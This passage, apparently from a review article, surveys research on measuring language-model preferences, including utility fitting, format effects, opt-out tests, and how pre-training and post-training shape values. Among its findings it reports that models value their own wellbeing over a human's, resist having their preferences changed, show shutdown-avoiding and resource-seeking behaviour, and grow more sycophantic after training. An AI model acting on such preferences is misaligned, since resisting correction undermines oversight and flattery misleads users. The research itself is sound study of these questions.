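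The researchers then look for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. In the version that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) use in *Utility Engineering*, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[ (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ]

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. Suppose the outcomes are an apartment in New York, a horse and a kayak, and each has a variance of 0.5, so that the square root is 1. Here are the choices of two imaginary models and the best fit to each:

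| Choice | Consistent model | Best fit | Model with a cycle | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment over horse | 84% | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Horse over kayak | 69% | 69% | 84% | 50% |
| Apartment over kayak | 93% | 93% | 16% | 50% |

For the consistent model, the top two rows put the apartment 1 unit above the horse and the horse 0.5 above the kayak. The formula predicts that the model will choose the apartment over the kayak 93% of the time, and it does. The other model prefers the apartment to the horse, the horse to the kayak, and the kayak to the apartment. No set of utilities can fit this cycle, so the best fit gives all three the same utility and doesn't explain any of the preferences. If a model's preference in each pair were random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

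A model whose choices form a cycle can still have preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings together predict the choices of seven post-trained models better than a single ranking does. For example, a model might use three rankings equally often: apartment, horse, kayak; horse, kayak, apartment; and kayak, apartment, horse. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a cycle in which the model chooses the apartment over the horse, the horse over the kayak, and the kayak over the apartment, each 67% of the time.

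Another check, used in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), keeps one option fixed and changes the amount in the other. If the amount is the number of lives saved, a model that values lives should switch to that option at most once as the number rises, and not switch back.

### Coherent rankings in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many open models, on 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike. More capable models gave more coherent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for the largest models than for small ones.

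Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. They valued intermediate steps by what they were likely to lead to. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These answers are better evidence of a preference than more "A" or "B" answers would be, because the form of the question had changed.

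Some of the preferences were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life in the first country has the same utility as ten in the second, since ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to have their preferences changed. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models.

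For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings stayed much the same in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and when the questions appeared in the middle of long software logs, so they are not an accident of wording. But coherence is weaker evidence of a value system than it may seem, because a model that only predicted a person's answers would also produce few cycles, and larger models predict people better. Mazeika and colleagues had a Llama model answer as various American politicians, whose preferences it did not need to share, and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13.

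### Changing the format

All of those rewordings still made the model choose between two options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of lives in 11 countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way or the other. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair.

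Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between the populations of 15 countries.

Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. They think many forced choices together reveal a hidden bias, while Khan and colleagues think the forced choice produces it. "No preference" could also be a polite answer that the model learned in post-training. To test these explanations, researchers could have the model score aid requests one at a time, with the country changed at random. If the scores followed the forced-choice ranking, the bias would be present even without a forced choice and could affect people asking for aid.

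Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, compared five formats directly. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, including shutdown, loss of memory and repetitive work. Two formats asked for choices between outcomes, two asked how much of a cost the model would accept to earn points, and one asked for an exchange rate. Hung then divided the differences between models into a part that stayed the same across formats and a part that changed with the format:

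0.196 / (0.196 + 0.028) = 0.876

Nearly 88% of the differences between models' preferences depended on the format, compared with an average of 28% in simulated data where format had no real effect. The two choice formats agreed almost perfectly (r = 0.99), but the main choice format had almost no correlation with one of the cost formats (0.01) and a negative correlation with the other (−0.29). Only the models' attitudes to human oversight were reliable enough across formats to meet the usual standard for judging an individual case.

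Hung did this work in a research sprint, and his main analysis covers only five of the models because the other three gave too many unusable answers. The 88% figure also concerns differences between models, not preferences they all share. Still, researchers who use one format cannot assume that another would give the same result.

### Tasks, exits and effort

Most of these outcomes are hypothetical, so the model doesn't receive what it chooses. In other tests, the choice has a consequence within the conversation. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they preferred with where they went in a virtual environment and which topics they chose to discuss. Statements and behaviour correlated reliably, though more closely in some models than in others, and changing the set-up altered the responses.

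*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) lets models end a conversation by using a software tool, by writing a particular phrase, or by answering a question about whether to leave. Answers to the question depended strongly on which option came first, so the paper reports results for both orders.

Anthropic publishes welfare assessments of its Claude models. In one of its tests, the model chooses between doing a task and opting out, and a formula turns the choices into ratings, with opting out fixed at zero:

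P(do the task) = 1 / (1 + e^(−rating))

A task with a rating of −2 would be chosen over opting out 12% of the time. *do llms have stable preferences* repeated this kind of test on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 with two response formats. Whether a task rated above or below opting out never changed, but the size of its rating varied considerably. This result is more encouraging than Hung's, perhaps because models practise refusing tasks in post-training.

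Anthropic has also acted on the possibility that its models have preferences. According to Hung, it has let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end distressing conversations, and in November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of retired models and to question each model before retiring it. In Hung's data, attitudes to weight deletion and to leaving a distressing conversation were among the four attitudes that did not differ stably between models. The policies may still be sensible precautions, but answers to a single kind of question would only weakly support them.

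A more demanding test is whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first fitted utilities to models' choices. It then gave each model pairs of writing prompts that were identical except that one promised an outcome the model had ranked high if the work succeeded, and the other promised one it had ranked low. Judges compared 8,400 pairs of results without knowing which was which. As *Do LLMs Have Desires?* explains, the researchers chose tasks, such as persuasive essays and grant abstracts, where instructions to make an effort did improve the work. But the promise of a preferred outcome did not raise performance above the baseline.

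A person who cared about the outcome and believed the promise would probably have tried harder. The experiment shows that a high fitted utility is not enough to make a model work harder. It doesn't prove that the preferences are empty, because the models may not have believed the promise or may not have connected the quality of an essay with its consequences.

Other researchers have looked for preferences inside the network. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a critical review, describes a study by Ren and colleagues that fitted utilities to experiences the models had in conversation. A simple formula applied to the models' internal activity predicted 82.9% of their choices, compared with 84.6% for the fitted utilities. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* finds a pattern of activity that tracks a model's preferences even when a prompt gives it a different persona. The network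 evidently represents the current character's preferences, and this representation helps determine its choices. But a preference that reverses with a new persona is not stable in the way a preference about outcomes must be.

### Base models and their successors

All the models in Mazeika and colleagues' list are chat models. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, no known experiment with paired choices and fitted utilities has used a base model. This gap is serious because only a base model shows what training on prediction alone produces.

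One likely reason for the gap is that a base model may not answer the question as intended. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained every base model on example answers before testing it, because the model first had to learn to reply with an option's number. A base model that wrote "A" every time would look indifferent after averaging over both orders of the options. Mazeika and colleagues interpret a constant "A" from a chat model as indifference, with some evidence, but a base model may not have understood the task. The base model in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) also had trouble with its task. It could not apply a scoring guide, so the paper does not attribute the differences between base and post-trained models to changed preferences.

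Researchers can avoid the problem by reading the model's probabilities directly, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) do in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They began with reward models, which score answers during post-training. Developers usually make these by retraining a language model. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

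Christian and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the language models gave to 82 nouns. Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference appeared in both the chat versions and the base models, so it began before post-training. It was also surprisingly durable when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. This is the clearest evidence that a value-laden tendency can start in pre-training and survive later training, although giving a word a high probability is not the same as choosing between outcomes.

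*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) follows brand choices from the base model through each stage of post-training. It finds that a shift it measures is already present in every base model. In one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, direct answers also change a good deal during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers.

Pre-training text can also affect how a model behaves as an AI system. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added more positive writing about AI to the training text. After the same kinds of post-training, the resulting models behaved better than models trained without the added writing. Most of the benefit came from changes to the last 10% of base-model training.

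Other experiments show how much post-training can change a model's answers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one Llama base model on survey questions to which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. The share of Democratic answers in the training data ranged from 0% to 100%. After fine-tuning, the share of the models' partisan answers that matched the Democratic majority ranged from 0% to 99%. All the copies had the same predictive training, so the later examples must have caused the difference. The effect extended to questions outside the training data, though less strongly.

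Training history affected how stable these preferences were. An intervention intended to override them changed only 2% of answers in models that had learned Republican answers in two successive stages, compared with 58% in models that had remained neutral in both.

*Value Drifts* (2025) also finds that fine-tuning on examples largely sets a model's values. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed those values little, but could override them when the pairs differed strongly in values. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this later stage more than doubled how often OLMo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users, even though the training data were neutral.

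A tendency can also rise and then fall during post-training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested versions of OLMo 3 on 76 tasks designed to detect behaviour useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The model showed this behaviour in 19 tasks after fine-tuning, 29 after training on pairs of answers, 35 partway through reinforcement learning, and 9 at the end. The comparison doesn't include a base model, so it cannot show how much of the behaviour in the first 19 tasks came from pretraining on next-token prediction.

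Hung's study includes two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes, that share a base model but had different post-training. Their preferences had a correlation of only 0.05. This is weak evidence that post-training matters more than the base model, because Hermes gave usable answers only 37% of the time, and its results are so noisy that they hardly correlate with any other model's.

### Three explanations

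A measured preference could be a reproduction of preferences in human text, a product of post-training, or a wish for predictable input that the predictive objective created. These explanations make different forecasts:

| Test | Human text | Post-training | Wish for predictable input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model answers as different characters | The ranking changes with the character | No strong ranking of its own | Every character leans toward predictable text |
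| One base model has two kinds of post-training | Similar rankings | Different rankings | Both versions lean toward predictable text |
| Two base models learn from different texts, then have the same post-training | Different rankings | Similar rankings | Both models lean toward predictable text |
| A model chooses between predictable and unpredictable text | Whichever people would choose | Whichever post-training favoured | The predictable text, even at a small cost |

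Many of the measured preferences are what one would expect a model to learn from human text. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models prefer saving more lives to fewer, people to animals, and elephants to cockroaches. The results on love and freedom and on writing about AI also support this explanation, as does Byrnes's view that pre-training turns observed behaviour directly into the model's own. Post-training better explains the partisan answers and the increase in flattery, because each changed while the base model stayed the same. The two explanations are compatible, since pre-training could supply a range of possible preferences and post-training could make some of them much more likely.

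The evidence that the predictive objective itself shapes these preferences is much weaker. Larger models have more similar utilities, which a shared objective could explain, but Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the cause is overlapping training data. The preferences the models share also have no obvious connection to predictability. For example, they value a cockroach's life less than an elephant's, but any difference in how hard the two are to predict in a sentence is too small to explain this.

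The way base models are trained is another reason to doubt that they seek text that is easier to predict. Unlike a forecaster whose predictions affect the outcome, a base model cannot change the text it learns from, so no update could have strengthened such a habit. The habit could still arise as an accident of generalisation, so it would be worth testing for in an experiment.

### Would a model choose text it predicts well?

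There seems to be no published test of this. The nearest evidence concerns what models write. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity than people's answers. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal per token, so lower perplexity means that ChatGPT's answers were easier for a language model to predict.

This could reflect a preference for predictable text, or it could result from the way software picks tokens. Suppose one word follows in 70% of texts and another in 30%. People's choices then have an average surprisal of 0.61 nats, or a perplexity of 1.8. Software that always picks the more common word has a surprisal of 0.36 nats and a perplexity of 1.4. It would pick that word whether the text that followed was easy or hard to predict.

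A proper test would let the model choose what it reads next, like the test suggested for RPT and RLP. Researchers could measure its surprisal on similar pages with its weights fixed, then offer it a detective story and a page that repeats one line. Most readers would prefer the story, so a model that reproduces human preferences should choose it too, while a model that favors predictable input should choose the repeated line. The model would first have to read samples of both, since it may not otherwise have information about which it predicts better. To rule out a simple preference for repetition, researchers could also offer two equally dull lists of numbers, one in order and one shuffled.

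They would then change how the model gets each text, for example by having it call a tool, ask the user or give up a few points. The exits in *The LLM Has Left The Chat* could serve as another check, by showing whether models leave unpredictable conversations sooner than equally friendly predictable ones. They could also give a base model the same choice inside stories with different narrators. If it chose the repeated line as readily for a bored narrator as for a tired one, and kept doing so when the line was harder to get, neither human text nor post-training would easily explain the choice.
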